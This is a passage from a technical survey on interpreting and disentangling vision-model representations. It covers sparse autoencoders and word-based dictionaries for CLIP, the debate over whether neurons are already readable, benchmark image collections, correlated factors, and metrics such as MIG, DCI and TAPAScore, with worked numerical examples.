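Kubaty and colleagues compared CEDAR with four SAEs on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet photographs. They adjusted every method to leave the same share of the embeddings' variation unexplained, then counted the active entries.

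| Method | Available entries | Active, 25% unexplained | Active, 35% unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK SAE | 6,144 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| TopK SAE | 6,144 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 6,144 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| ReLU SAE | 6,144 | 27.3 | 6.8 |
| CEDAR | 768 | 11.5 | 2.7 |

CEDAR does well for a code with an eighth of the entries, and in small user studies people preferred its words to those from the Matryoshka SAE. But the BatchTopK SAE needed fewer active entries at every level tested, even after Kubaty and colleagues accounted for the extra information it takes to choose from 6,144 entries rather than 768. Misaligned axes therefore explain part of the entanglement in CLIP, but extra directions also seem to help. CEDAR is exactly reversible only when it keeps all its coordinates, and at the settings in the table it loses as much information as the SAEs do.

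### Fixing the dictionary to words

A builder can avoid naming entries afterwards by using words as the dictionary. SpLiCE, a method from 2024, takes CLIP's text vectors for a list of words as the rows of a matrix C. For each image embedding x, it finds the weights w that minimise

‖x − wᵀC‖² + ‖w‖₁.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most weights to zero. For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the largest weights might belong to "dog" and "grass".

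Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, identify a problem with this objective. CLIP's image and text vectors have different geometries, so a combination of words can't fully rebuild an image's embedding. Their method, GRACE, aims to preserve the relations between images instead:

1. It measures the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and each word's text vector.
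2. A small network looks at the image and reduces the similarities of less relevant words, such as redundant synonyms.
3. A softmax turns the results into weights that sum to 1. With a temperature of 0.05, values of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 for three words become weights of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01.
4. The method adds up the word vectors according to these weights and applies a learned rotation, the same for every image, to bring the sum closer to the image embeddings.

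One loss makes each rebuilt embedding closer to its own original than to other images' embeddings. Another preserves similarities between images, so two photographs with a cosine similarity of 0.8 should stay close to 0.8 after rebuilding. A third encourages few active words, and a fourth encourages similar words for images in the same category. The fourth needs category labels, but nobody has to label the concepts.

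The table shows how well the rebuilt embeddings work when a classifier compares them with class names. EXPLAIN-R gathers evidence for each word from a captioning model.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with CLIP, ImageNet | Agreement with CLIP, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.9% | – | – |
| SpLiCE | 42.9% | 51.3% | 26.1% |
| EXPLAIN-R | 50.8% | 50.2% | 16.6% |
| GRACE | 48.0% | 60.2% | 41.8% |

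GRACE follows CLIP's own predictions most closely, though EXPLAIN-R is more accurate on ImageNet. All three lose much more than CFM. The ImageNet figures aren't directly comparable, because CFM trains a classifier on its concepts. But CFM's region-labelling test also compares rebuilt embeddings with words, and the loss there was only 0.1 points. Learned directions can hold visual detail that no word in the list describes.

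Words give a compact description. In a test on videos, a simple classifier identified the main activity, such as cooking or sport, from the weights alone. It needed about 28 concepts with GRACE and 633 with SpLiCE, though average precision was lower with GRACE (73.3% against 86.1%). Similarities computed from GRACE's weights also matched people's ratings of video pairs slightly better than the original model's scores did (rank correlation 0.563 against 0.517).

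However, labeling a concept with a fixed word doesn't guarantee that the concept matches the word's meaning. Among the strongest concepts for ImageNet's volcano photographs are "chile" and "indonesia", and the strongest for rickshaws is "tokyo". "Casio g", part of the name of a watch, is active for cassette players and oscilloscopes. These weights can help find biases by revealing associations in the model, but they are misleading as descriptions, since a photograph of a volcano rarely shows which country it is in.

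### The view that neurons are already readable

All these methods assume that a network's own units are too mixed to interpret. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for this assumption. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI startup, and calls the text an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

The most famous mixed neuron, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). A second well-known example seemed to show a car concept spreading across unrelated dog neurons, as superposition would predict. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, says no later neuron recovers the car concept from that combination.

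The essay also reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after Cammarata added later improvements in network design without changing the model's size or training data. The same held across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This doesn't fit the idea that networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they have too few neurons, which predicts that the smallest versions would have the most mixed neurons.

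The comparison across sizes is the strongest part of the case, but it covers only one family of image classifiers. Training a model to sort images into named classes may make the neurons in its last layer easier to interpret. DINOv2 learns without class names, and *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron in its last layer that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. A shape common to those images might explain that neuron too, but nobody has shown one.

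Bağcı and colleagues split such neurons without an SAE. Suppose a neuron computes 2q₁ + 3q₂ + q₃ from three units in the previous layer, and dogs activate it mainly through q₁ and oceans mainly through q₂. Their method, DUNE, replaces it with two neurons, 2q₁ + 0.5q₃ for dogs and 3q₂ + 0.5q₃ for oceans. The two always add up to the original value, so the network's output doesn't change, whereas an SAE introduces a reconstruction error. DUNE can divide a mixed neuron but doesn't combine the parts of a concept spread over several neurons.

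Even if Cammarata is right that neurons are readable, embeddings may still need to be decomposed. In a transformer, neurons are the hidden units inside each layer, and layers pass information through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. SAEs for CLIP and DINOv2 usually decompose patch or image embeddings, which come from that stream.

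Other replies concern the essay's wider claims about language models. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons in language models are sparse and that short descriptions can predict when they respond. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested sparsity in 23 language models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but the number still rose, about twentyfold from the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model.

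### When to extract and when to train

Extraction suits ordinary photographs with many possible concepts, most of them absent from any one image. The training that takes the most compute is already complete, and the SAE adds only two linear layers. Before starting, a builder can label a few hundred images for an important concept and train a linear classifier on the embeddings. If the classifier fails, a rotation can't help and an SAE is unlikely to. If it succeeds and the list of concepts is short, a linear classifier for each concept may be enough.

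For a longer list of concepts known in advance, a dictionary of words is the simplest choice, provided some loss of accuracy is acceptable. A learned dictionary is better when the goal is to find concepts nobody has listed, or when later tasks need nearly all the original information. It is worth training several learned dictionaries from different random starts and giving more weight to entries that recur.

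Training a new encoder makes more sense when a few continuous factors are always present, such as the angle, size and lighting of a part under a factory camera. An SAE tends to split each factor across many entries, while a model trained on pairs or a few labels can give each its own dimension. A new encoder is also better for images unlike any in the pretrained model's data, or when a person needs to change one factor and generate the resulting picture. CLIP and DINOv2 have no decoder to turn an edited embedding back into an image, so the builder would have to train one or connect a separate generator.

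## From simple objects and faces to ordinary photographs

Most of the high scores for separating factors come from a few image collections. In five of the six below, the factors vary independently and each image is labeled with their true values.

| Collection | Images | Factors | Objects per image | Independent factors? | True values known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 737,280 | 5 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
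| 3D Shapes (object in a room) | 480,000 | 6 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 17,568 | 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| SmallNORB (toys) | 48,600 | 5 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| MPI3D (object on a robot arm) | 1,036,800 | 7 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | 202,599 | No complete list | 1 face | No | Only 40 yes-or-no labels |

The simplest of these are nearly solved. The model in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* reaches a DCI score of 0.977 out of 1 on 3D Shapes without labels. But it scores 0.710 on the simplest version of MPI3D and 0.487 on Cars3D, which has only three factors.

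### Why simple objects and face crops suit these methods

A VAE suits images with a few factors that are always present, as in 3D Shapes, where every picture shows one object and only six factors vary.

Face crops come close to the same conditions. Nearly every face has a skin tone, an expression and a gaze direction. *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018) describes CelebA as having large variations in pose and cluttered backgrounds, but the dataset also includes a cropped version, which *IB-GAN* (2025) uses. According to *Facial Attributes* (2018), the crops are aligned using hand-marked landmarks. Alignment puts the eyes and mouth in nearly the same place in every picture, which removes much of the variation in position, size and tilt before training starts. A change in hair colour then affects roughly the same pixels in each one.

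Plain backgrounds help too. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) placed the shapes from dSprites on random patches of *The Scream*. The factors were unchanged, but the models' reconstructions lost the shape. A VAE is trained to reconstruct every pixel, so a detailed background can use up the capacity needed to encode a small object.

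### What a street photograph changes

A disentangled code for photographs of city streets would have to separate many factors that tend to occur together, such as wet roads and umbrellas, or darkness and headlights. Almeida, Kawai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification* that forcing related concepts such as "ocean" and "blue" to be independent can distort the structure of the data.

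Other factors exist only in some images. The colour of a cyclist's helmet has no value when there is no cyclist, but a VAE still has to output a number for it. The VAE's training penalty is lowest when that number is pure noise, so the decoder receives a random value that could equally stand for a red or a green helmet. A second dimension could record whether there is a cyclist, but the helmet dimension would then have meaning only when the second one indicates a cyclist. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by leaving most of their entries at zero.

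A street also contains several objects, and the code has to record which attributes belong to which object, as with the red cube and blue sphere in the earlier example. With five vehicles in five colours, 120 pairings fit the same list of vehicles and colours. Giving every object its own code solves this, but the codes then need an order. If they are ordered from left to right, two codes swap places when a car overtakes a bus, even though the scene has barely changed. The method that learns from labelled CLEVR scenes therefore has to match its slots to the objects before comparing them with the labels.

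Finally, nobody can list every factor in a street scene, such as shop signs, reflections, roadworks and the weather. Jung and colleagues, whose method mixes the codes of two images, acknowledge that real factors may be unknown, or more complicated than a set of attributes or objects. Without a complete list, researchers also have no true values to score a code against. They have therefore mostly studied these difficulties in scenes they control, changing one or two conditions at a time.

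### When two factors go together

Tall people usually have long feet, so a model that sees only photographs of people may store height and foot length as a single "size". Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, use this example to explain the problem, then measure it with 4,260 models. They linked two factors in dSprites, 3D Shapes or MPI3D and left the others independent. In one version of 3D Shapes, they drew the object's size s and the viewing angle a, both scaled to run from 0 to 1, with a probability proportional to

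exp(−(s − a)²/(2σ²)).

A smaller σ means a stronger link. At σ = 0.2, the smallest object is about 270,000 times less likely to appear at the largest angle than at the smallest.

Training a VAE with an independent prior favors entangling such factors. Suppose size and angle follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8. If each has its own dimension, the mismatch with the prior adds 0.51 nats per image to the training loss. But the sum and difference of the two factors are uncorrelated, so after rescaling they match the prior exactly and this penalty disappears. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that when the factors depend on each other but the prior is independent, a model can match the distribution of images perfectly only if its code is entangled. The incorrect code therefore fits better than the correct one, whereas the two fit equally well in the 2019 impossibility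 theorem.

The trained models often behaved as predicted. When the link was strong, one dimension typically made size and angle rise together, and another changed them in opposite directions. The table gives a score for how hard it is to separate two factors in the code, averaged over models trained without labels. The last column is the median for the unlinked pairs at σ = 0.2.

| Linked factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No link | Other pairs |
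|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the arm's two movements | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large only on 3D Shapes. On the other two datasets, the models separated even unlinked factors less well, so linking factors made less difference. Standard disentanglement scores computed over all the factors didn't reveal the problem.

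With 100 labelled images, a linear regression could replace the two mixed dimensions with estimates of size and angle, which lowered the score at σ = 0.2 from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels lowered it only slightly further, to 0.15. This correction could fail for factors with no natural order, such as colour. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor worked better still and often gave a perfect DCI score, even though the pairs followed the same correlation as the rest of the data. But these experiments linked only two factors at a time, and the researchers could produce as many pairs as they needed. In photographs of streets, dozens of factors are linked, and it is hard to find two images that differ only in whether the road is wet.

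### Photographs of a robot arm

Camera images contain imperfections that renderings leave out, such as lens errors and complicated reflections. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2019) introduced the MPI3D dataset to find out how much these differences matter. The researchers built a platform with a robot arm, three cameras at different heights and black sheets to keep out stray light. The arm held a 3D-printed object in one of six colours, six shapes and two sizes, in front of one of three background colours. Each of its two joints moved through 40 positions. The researchers photographed all 1,036,800 combinations, then rendered the same scenes twice, once realistically and once in a simplified style.

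The researchers trained 270 models using the six VAE methods from the 2019 study of unlabelled images. The models reconstructed the photographs less accurately than either set of renderings. Some of the best models separated camera height, background colour, object size and the arm's movements, though imperfectly. They did poorly on some shapes, such as pyramids and cones, and on some colours, such as olive and brown, perhaps because these differences change the pixels only slightly.

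Models trained on renderings worked badly on photographs. Those trained on the simplified renderings could not reconstruct the photographs at all. Those trained on the realistic ones usually got the background, camera height and arm position right, but often drew the wrong object. The settings transferred better than the models. A setting that did best on the simplified renderings beat a randomly chosen one on the photographs 78% of the time, compared with 72% for settings chosen on the realistic renderings and 50% for chance. With only three random seeds per setting, the difference between 78% and 72% may not mean much.

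Photographs aren't necessarily harder for a model that trains on them. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) tests the DEAR method on the same scenes, and the table lists FactorVAE scores for DEAR and β-TCVAE.

| Trained on | Tested on | DEAR | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic renderings | Realistic renderings | 0.954 | 0.580 |
| Photographs | Photographs | 0.958 | 0.579 |
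| Realistic renderings | Photographs | 0.488 | 0.361 |
| Photographs | Realistic renderings | 0.557 | 0.344 |

Both methods did as well on photographs as on renderings, and both did much worse when the type of image changed after training. However, the photographs in MPI3D are very different from ordinary ones. Each shows one object against a plain background, and together they cover every combination of factors.

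### Collisions, clutter and hidden factors

In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) made the scene itself harder. A robot finger with three joints moves around a cube in a bowl-shaped stage and can hide part of the cube from view. The seven factors have 2.9 billion combinations, but nearly half are impossible because the fingertip can't pass through the cube or the floor. The million rendered training images cover about one in 1,500 of the rest. The researchers also took 1,809 camera images of the real robot and recorded the true factor values.

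The small network from the 2019 study never captured all seven factors, so Dittadi and colleagues built a much deeper one. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half without labels and half on pairs of images that differed in one factor. The models trained without labels learned entangled codes. Of those trained on pairs, 29% had a DCI score above 0.99. Some of the models that separated the factors well could draw the finger passing through the cube, which never happens in the training images. A model with a large enough network and suitable training pairs can therefore separate the factors despite occlusion and impossible combinations.

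That success didn't carry over to the camera images. The researchers trained predictors to read the factors from the codes of rendered images, then tested them on images of the real robot without further training. Models with better-separated codes were at most slightly more accurate. Adding noise to the training images helped much more, and the average error in the cube's position fell below 5% of its range in each direction. In example outputs, the models redrew camera images as recognisable simulated scenes.

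In *Transferring disentangled representations*, Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024) trained VAEs on pairs of synthetic images, then trained them further on photographs from the RGB-D Objects collection, this time without factor labels. These photographs of household objects are closer to everyday ones, with varied backgrounds, clutter and occlusion. The collection records the values of three factors, but not of others such as lighting. The table shows how accurately a classifier could identify each known factor after the models had trained on coloured dSprites and then on the photographs.

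| Factor | Guessing | Whole code | Best single dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category of object (51) | 2.0% | 88.9% | 38.3% |
| Camera elevation (4) | 25.0% | 65.0% | 47.8% |
| Pose (263) | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The code contained plenty of information about the category, but spread it over several dimensions. One number is an awkward way to store 51 unordered categories, so that row may exaggerate the problem. But the DCI score was also low, at 0.078 on the photographs before the extra training and 0.055 after it. Transfer failed completely for pose, perhaps because dSprites contains only flat shapes, with no 3D rotation to learn from. In general, Dapueto and colleagues found that factors transferred better when they looked similar in the synthetic and real images, and that hidden factors limited what further training could achieve.

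### Why faces look more successful than they are

Many methods convincingly edit real photographs of faces, but a realistic edit isn't evidence that the model changed only one factor.

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA's labels, more than eight million in all, which record a yes-or-no answer for each of 40 attributes in every picture. *From A Glance to "Gotcha"* (2020) counts 115,114 different combinations of answers, the most common of which occurs in 358 pictures. If the 40 answers were independent coin flips, the chance of finding even one matching pair of pictures would be only about 2%. The repeats could arise because some answers are much more common than others or because attributes go together, and the counts alone don't show which. But some links are obvious. Someone who is bald has no fringe, people with heavy makeup usually wear lipstick, and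 stubble is almost entirely limited to men.

A dimension that mixes attributes that often occur together can still produce natural-looking pictures. A slider labelled "makeup" might also add lipstick, lengthen the hair and remove stubble. The result looks like many other celebrity photographs, so a viewer may think the edit worked. In 3D Shapes, by contrast, the mistake would be obvious if the wall changed colour whenever the floor did.

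Scores based on the labels can hide the same mistake. Suppose lipstick and heavy makeup have the same label in 90% of the pictures. A dimension that perfectly matches the makeup label then predicts lipstick correctly 90% of the time, but it is wrong in every picture where the two labels differ. Testing only on those pictures, about 20,000 in CelebA, would expose the problem.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* reports an attribute score of 0.913 on CelebA, compared with 0.137 for FactorVAE. For each attribute, this score measures how much better the most predictive dimension is than the second most predictive. One dimension could therefore score well for both lipstick and makeup, unless the evaluators leave out one of those attributes. The score also can't detect whether a dimension mixes an attribute with something unlabelled, such as lighting.

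### How far each kind of method has been tested

The same gap appears with street scenes. *Unsupervised Decomposition and Recombination with Discriminator-Driven Diffusion Models* (2026) uses Virtual KITTI 2, a collection of realistic renderings of roads and traffic, to test whether scenes look plausible after the model recombines their parts. It scores the model against known factors on Falcor3D, which contains simpler rendered scenes.

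The table shows this comparison for each kind of method. Ordinary photographs appear mainly in the last column. The household objects are an exception, and their factors were poorly separated.

| Kind of method | Hardest images checked against known factors | Hardest images with only examples or edits as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| VAEs without labels | Photographs of a robot arm (partly separated); rendered robot finger with collisions (entangled) | CelebA face crops |
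| Diffusion and flow models without labels | Simplified renderings of the robot arm; Falcor3D | Rendered street scenes |
| Discrete codes | Rendered kitchen with a robot arm and nine factors | ImageNet photographs, divided into parts |
| Image pairs | Household photographs, after training on synthetic pairs (poorly separated) | Camera images of the robot finger, redrawn as simulated scenes |
| A separate code for each object | CLEVR scenes with up to ten rendered objects | Rendered objects, with one part of an object's code replaced |
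| Words and vision-language models | Pictures of toys, using true labels instead of a model's | Photographs from 20 ImageNet classes |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar dictionaries | No full set of factors, only images with labelled parts | ImageNet and web photographs |

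## Measuring how well the factors are separated

Researchers use several scores for how well a code separates the factors. These scores measure different properties, so the same code can get close to 1 on one of them and 0 on another. Nearly all of them require the true value of every factor, so a collection of photographs with only some attributes labelled needs another kind of test.

### Three properties of a code

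*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) traces modularity, compactness and informativeness to two independent proposals from 2018. A code is modular if each dimension encodes at most one factor, and compact if each factor is encoded by a single dimension. The DCI scores measure modularity under the name disentanglement (D), compactness under the name completeness (C), and informativeness (I). When a paper reports a single DCI score, the score is usually D.

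Informativeness, or how well a predictor can recover the factors, depends on how powerful that predictor is. Raw pixels contain every visible factor, but recovering them takes a large network. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a score for explicitness, which is 1 if the simplest predictor does as well as any larger one. On photographs of the robot arm in MPI3D, autoencoder codes with 10 and 500 dimensions were almost equally informative (0.99 and 1.0), but the longer code was more explicit (0.93 against 0.72). Because longer codes tend to be more explicit, Eastwood and colleagues recommend reporting a code's size along with its scores.

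### The FactorVAE score

Kim and Mnih's score tests modularity by holding one factor still:

1. Choose a factor, such as wall colour, and collect a batch of images that share one value of it while everything else varies.
2. Encode the images. For each latent dimension, divide its variance in the batch by its variance over the whole dataset.
3. Record the dimension with the lowest result. If a dimension follows only wall colour, its result is 0.
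4. After many batches, assign each dimension to the factor for which it came lowest most often. The score is the share of new batches in which this assignment identifies the fixed factor.

The older β-VAE score can fail to penalize a model for ignoring a factor, because its classifier can identify that factor by elimination. If no dimension stays constant, the fixed factor must be the one the model ignores. Kim and Mnih's version avoids this by counting a factor only if some dimension varies least when that factor is fixed. But two dimensions can encode the same factor without lowering this newer score, so it doesn't test compactness.

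### The mutual information gap

The mutual information gap (MIG), which Chen and colleagues introduced, tests compactness. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor v, the gap is

(I(z₁; v) − I(z₂; v)) / H(v),

where z₁ and z₂ are the two dimensions with the most information about v, and H(v) is the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average over all factors.

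A factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits. If the best dimension carries 1.6 bits about it and the second best carries 0.3, the gap is (1.6 − 0.3)/2 = 0.65. If the second best carried 1.5 bits, as it might in a rotated code, the gap would be only 0.05, even though the best dimension would still carry 1.6 bits.

The SAP score (separated attribute predictability) also compares the two best dimensions. It rates each dimension by how accurately a simple classifier can predict the factor from that dimension alone, rather than by how much information the dimension carries about the factor.

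### The DCI scores

To compute D and C, researchers train a predictor for each factor and record how much it relies on each dimension of the code. They then scale these importances so that they sum to 1 for each factor. For example, if a code has three dimensions and the factors are size and colour, the three importances for size sum to 1, and so do the three for colour.

| Dimension | Importance for size | Importance for colour | Share of all importance | Dimension's score |
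|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is first scaled to sum to 1. A dimension's score is then 1 minus the entropy of its row, using logarithms whose base is the number of factors. Dimension 2 is equally important for both factors, so its entropy is 1 and its score is 0. D is the average of the scores, weighted by each dimension's share of the importance. In this example, D = 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

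C uses the same calculation on the columns, with the number of dimensions as the base of the logarithm. Each column contains 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so its entropy is 0.46 and C is 0.54. Informativeness comes from the predictors' errors and doesn't depend on the table.

The entangled 3D Shapes code from the first section shows how far these scores can differ. If all six factors have the same variance, a linear predictor recovers each factor perfectly by giving that factor's own entry a weight of 2/3 and the other five −1/3. Informativeness is therefore 1, but D and C are both about 0.02.

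### How the scores disagree

A smaller example shows how modularity differs from compactness. Let a and b be two independent factors, each equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Both factors can be recovered exactly from each of the three codes below.

| Code | FactorVAE score | MIG | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4a + b, and a constant | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two binary digits for a and two for b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

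In the second code, one number from 0 to 15 holds everything. No other dimension contains any information about a or b, so the gap is as large as possible, even though nobody can change one factor without knowing how to unpack the number. In the third code, every dimension belongs to one factor, but each factor's two digits carry 1 bit apiece, so the gap is 0. (The value for C assumes that the predictor relies on both digits equally.)

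The second kind of failure also occurs in trained models. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that heavy penalties could push all the factors of a simple dataset into one latent dimension, and the MIG then became large. Its experiments excluded such cases.

Most of these scores tended to agree across the VAEs that Locatello and colleagues trained without labels, but not for every model. On 3D Shapes, one model had a MIG of 0.66 and a D of 0.77, while another had a MIG of 0.33 and a D of 0.94. When the researchers changed one dimension at a time, the factors looked about equally well separated in both models' images. Someone who compared only the MIGs would conclude that the first model was twice as good.

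The scores also depend on how researchers fill in the table of dimensions and factors. For the same model, the most entangled pair appeared to be object colour and size when the table held importances from decision trees, but viewing angle and wall colour when it held mutual information. Locatello and colleagues recommend using the DCI calculation, ideally with both kinds of table.

### When factors go together

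Suppose a collection of fruit is half bananas and half strawberries. Nine in ten bananas are yellow and the rest red, while nine in ten strawberries are red and the rest yellow. A code with one dimension for shape and one for colour separates the factors perfectly. But the colour dimension also carries 0.53 bits about shape, because yellow fruit are usually bananas, so the MIG is only 0.47.

Almudévar and Ortega propose two scores that avoid this problem. Minimality is the share of a dimension's information that concerns its best-matching factor, I(z; y)/H(z). Sufficiency is the share of a factor's information that its best dimension holds, I(z; y)/H(y). Both are 1 for the fruit code. If the shape dimension also held one bit about shadows, its minimality would fall to 0.5. In a test with constructed codes, minimality was the only score that fell when the codes included such irrelevant detail.

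However, the new scores can be higher just because the factors are correlated. A code that stores only the fruit's colour has an average sufficiency of 0.77, because colour usually predicts the shape. If shape and colour were independent, it would be 0.5. Almudévar and Ortega want a mixed code to score higher when the factors are more dependent. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) instead require that a score depend only on the encoder, not on how often factor values occur together. The first rule may suit someone who will use the code on similar data. The second is safer for someone who wants to edit one factor alone or who expects unusual combinations, such as yellow strawberries.

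Existing scores can also miss entanglement. Träuble and colleagues linked two factors, and scores computed over all the factors missed the entanglement between them. When only those two factors were scored, DCI detected it, but the other scores showed weak trends or none.

Joshi and colleagues focus on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each factor with one dimension and averages the correlations. Zheng and colleagues used a measure of this kind to compare their unrotated and rotated codes. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on recovering hidden factors and found that 25 used the MCC. They prove that it approaches 1 for an entangled code as the factors become more correlated. It also stays at 1 when a code keeps only one of ten factors, because it counts only matched pairs.

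Random codes can get a high MCC, reaching 0.83 when they had half as many dimensions as there were labelled examples. The sample was probably very small, since the paper's estimate of the noise level, √(2 ln m / n) for m dimensions and n examples, is only about 0.13 for 64 dimensions and 500 images. Longer codes can also inflate D, which rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 for one family of entangled codes as the number of dimensions grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors.

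### The need for true factor values

Locatello and colleagues found that the scores were fairly stable across repeated calculations with 10,000 labelled examples, but much less stable with 100. The FactorVAE score also requires batches of images that share exactly one factor value. These are easy to produce with a renderer but hard to find among photographs.

Kim and Mnih wrote in 2018 that when the true factors were unknown, the only option was to change one dimension of the representation at a time and look at the resulting images. They considered this too slow and subjective for comparing methods.

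### Matching dictionary entries to labelled attributes

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) work with partial labels instead. They ask which SAE entries correspond to attributes people have already labelled, such as a bird's striped breast. Because one concept may be split across several entries, they match each attribute to a small group of them.

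An entry counts as active in an image if its value is above zero. The F1 score measures how well the active images match the labelled ones:

F1 = 2 × (images both active and labelled) / (active images + labelled images).

Suppose there are eight images and the first five have the label "striped".

| Entry | Active in images | F1 with images 1–5 | F1 with images 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
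| B | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | 4, 5, 7 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The procedure first picks entry A, which has the highest F1, and sets aside images 1 to 3. That leaves images 4 and 5 to be explained, so it picks C next. The group of A and C counts as active when either entry is, and its F1 with the original label is 0.91. Adding B would add image 6 and lower the F1 to 0.83, so the procedure stops. Choosing the two best entries from the first column of scores would have given A and B, which together reach only 0.67 because they are active on the same striped images.

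Klotz and colleagues usually allow up to three entries per group. They recommend favouring precision when picking each entry, which gives the same choices in this example. The overall matching score is the average F1 over all attributes. A large dictionary is more likely to contain a match by chance, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

### Changing one attribute

A good match can still be a coincidence. One entry matched the label "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most strongly all showed tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore built pairs of images that should differ in a single labelled attribute.

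For synCUB, an image generator edited one feature in bird photographs, for instance changing a solid breast to a spotted one, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. The final set has 2,933 pairs. For synCOCO, the generator removed one kind of object, such as umbrellas, from a scene. Of 9,000 synCOCO pairs, 2,534 were usable. People checked every pair in the final synCOCO set, but only the synCUB pairs that a classifier had flagged. In a blind check of 150 unflagged synCUB pairs, reviewers rejected about 11%, so some faulty edits probably remain in that set.

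The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched groups respond correctly to these changes. For each pair, a group's response is 1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. The score is the average response of the groups matched to the added attributes minus the average response of the groups matched to the removed ones.

For example, suppose 100 birds change from solid to striped. The "striped" group switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, an average change of 0.35. The "solid" group switches off in 30 and on in 10, an average change of −0.20. The TAPAScore is 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55. The maximum score is 2 for synCUB but 1 for synCOCO, where nothing is added.

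A group should also stay the same when its attribute doesn't change. Klotz and colleagues measured this separately and found that groups for untouched attributes changed in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They call this low, although about one unrelated group in five changed on the bird images. Some of these changes could come from faulty edits or from entries that several attributes share, such as one for yellow in both "yellow head" and "yellow throat".

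### Can the scores detect training?

Klotz and colleagues compared trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Only their matching score and TAPAScore differed reliably between them, and the TAPAScore fell to nearly zero without training.

Two of the alternatives were monosemanticity scores, which measure whether an entry stands for a single concept. The MonoSemanticity score (MS) measures the similarity of the images that strongly activate an entry. It barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones on either dataset. The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS), which uses a predictor trained to relate entries to attributes, failed on the bird photographs but not on the everyday scenes. Klotz and colleagues averaged both scores over all entries and acknowledge that neither was designed to rate a whole SAE, so they may still be useful for comparing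 individual entries.

A third alternative, CKNNA, measures whether images that are close together in the original embedding stay close in the SAE's code. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones, possibly because random projections often preserve distances well. A high CKNNA score is therefore weak evidence that the entries are meaningful.

### Larger dictionaries

The researchers also varied the dictionary from 128 to 4,096 entries. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but could respond worse to the edits. For a TopK SAE trained on CLIP's embeddings of bird photographs, the matching score improved up to 2,048 entries, while the TAPAScore peaked early, then dropped sharply. On synCOCO, three of the four SAE types responded worse at the largest sizes, even though their matching scores had levelled off or were still improving.

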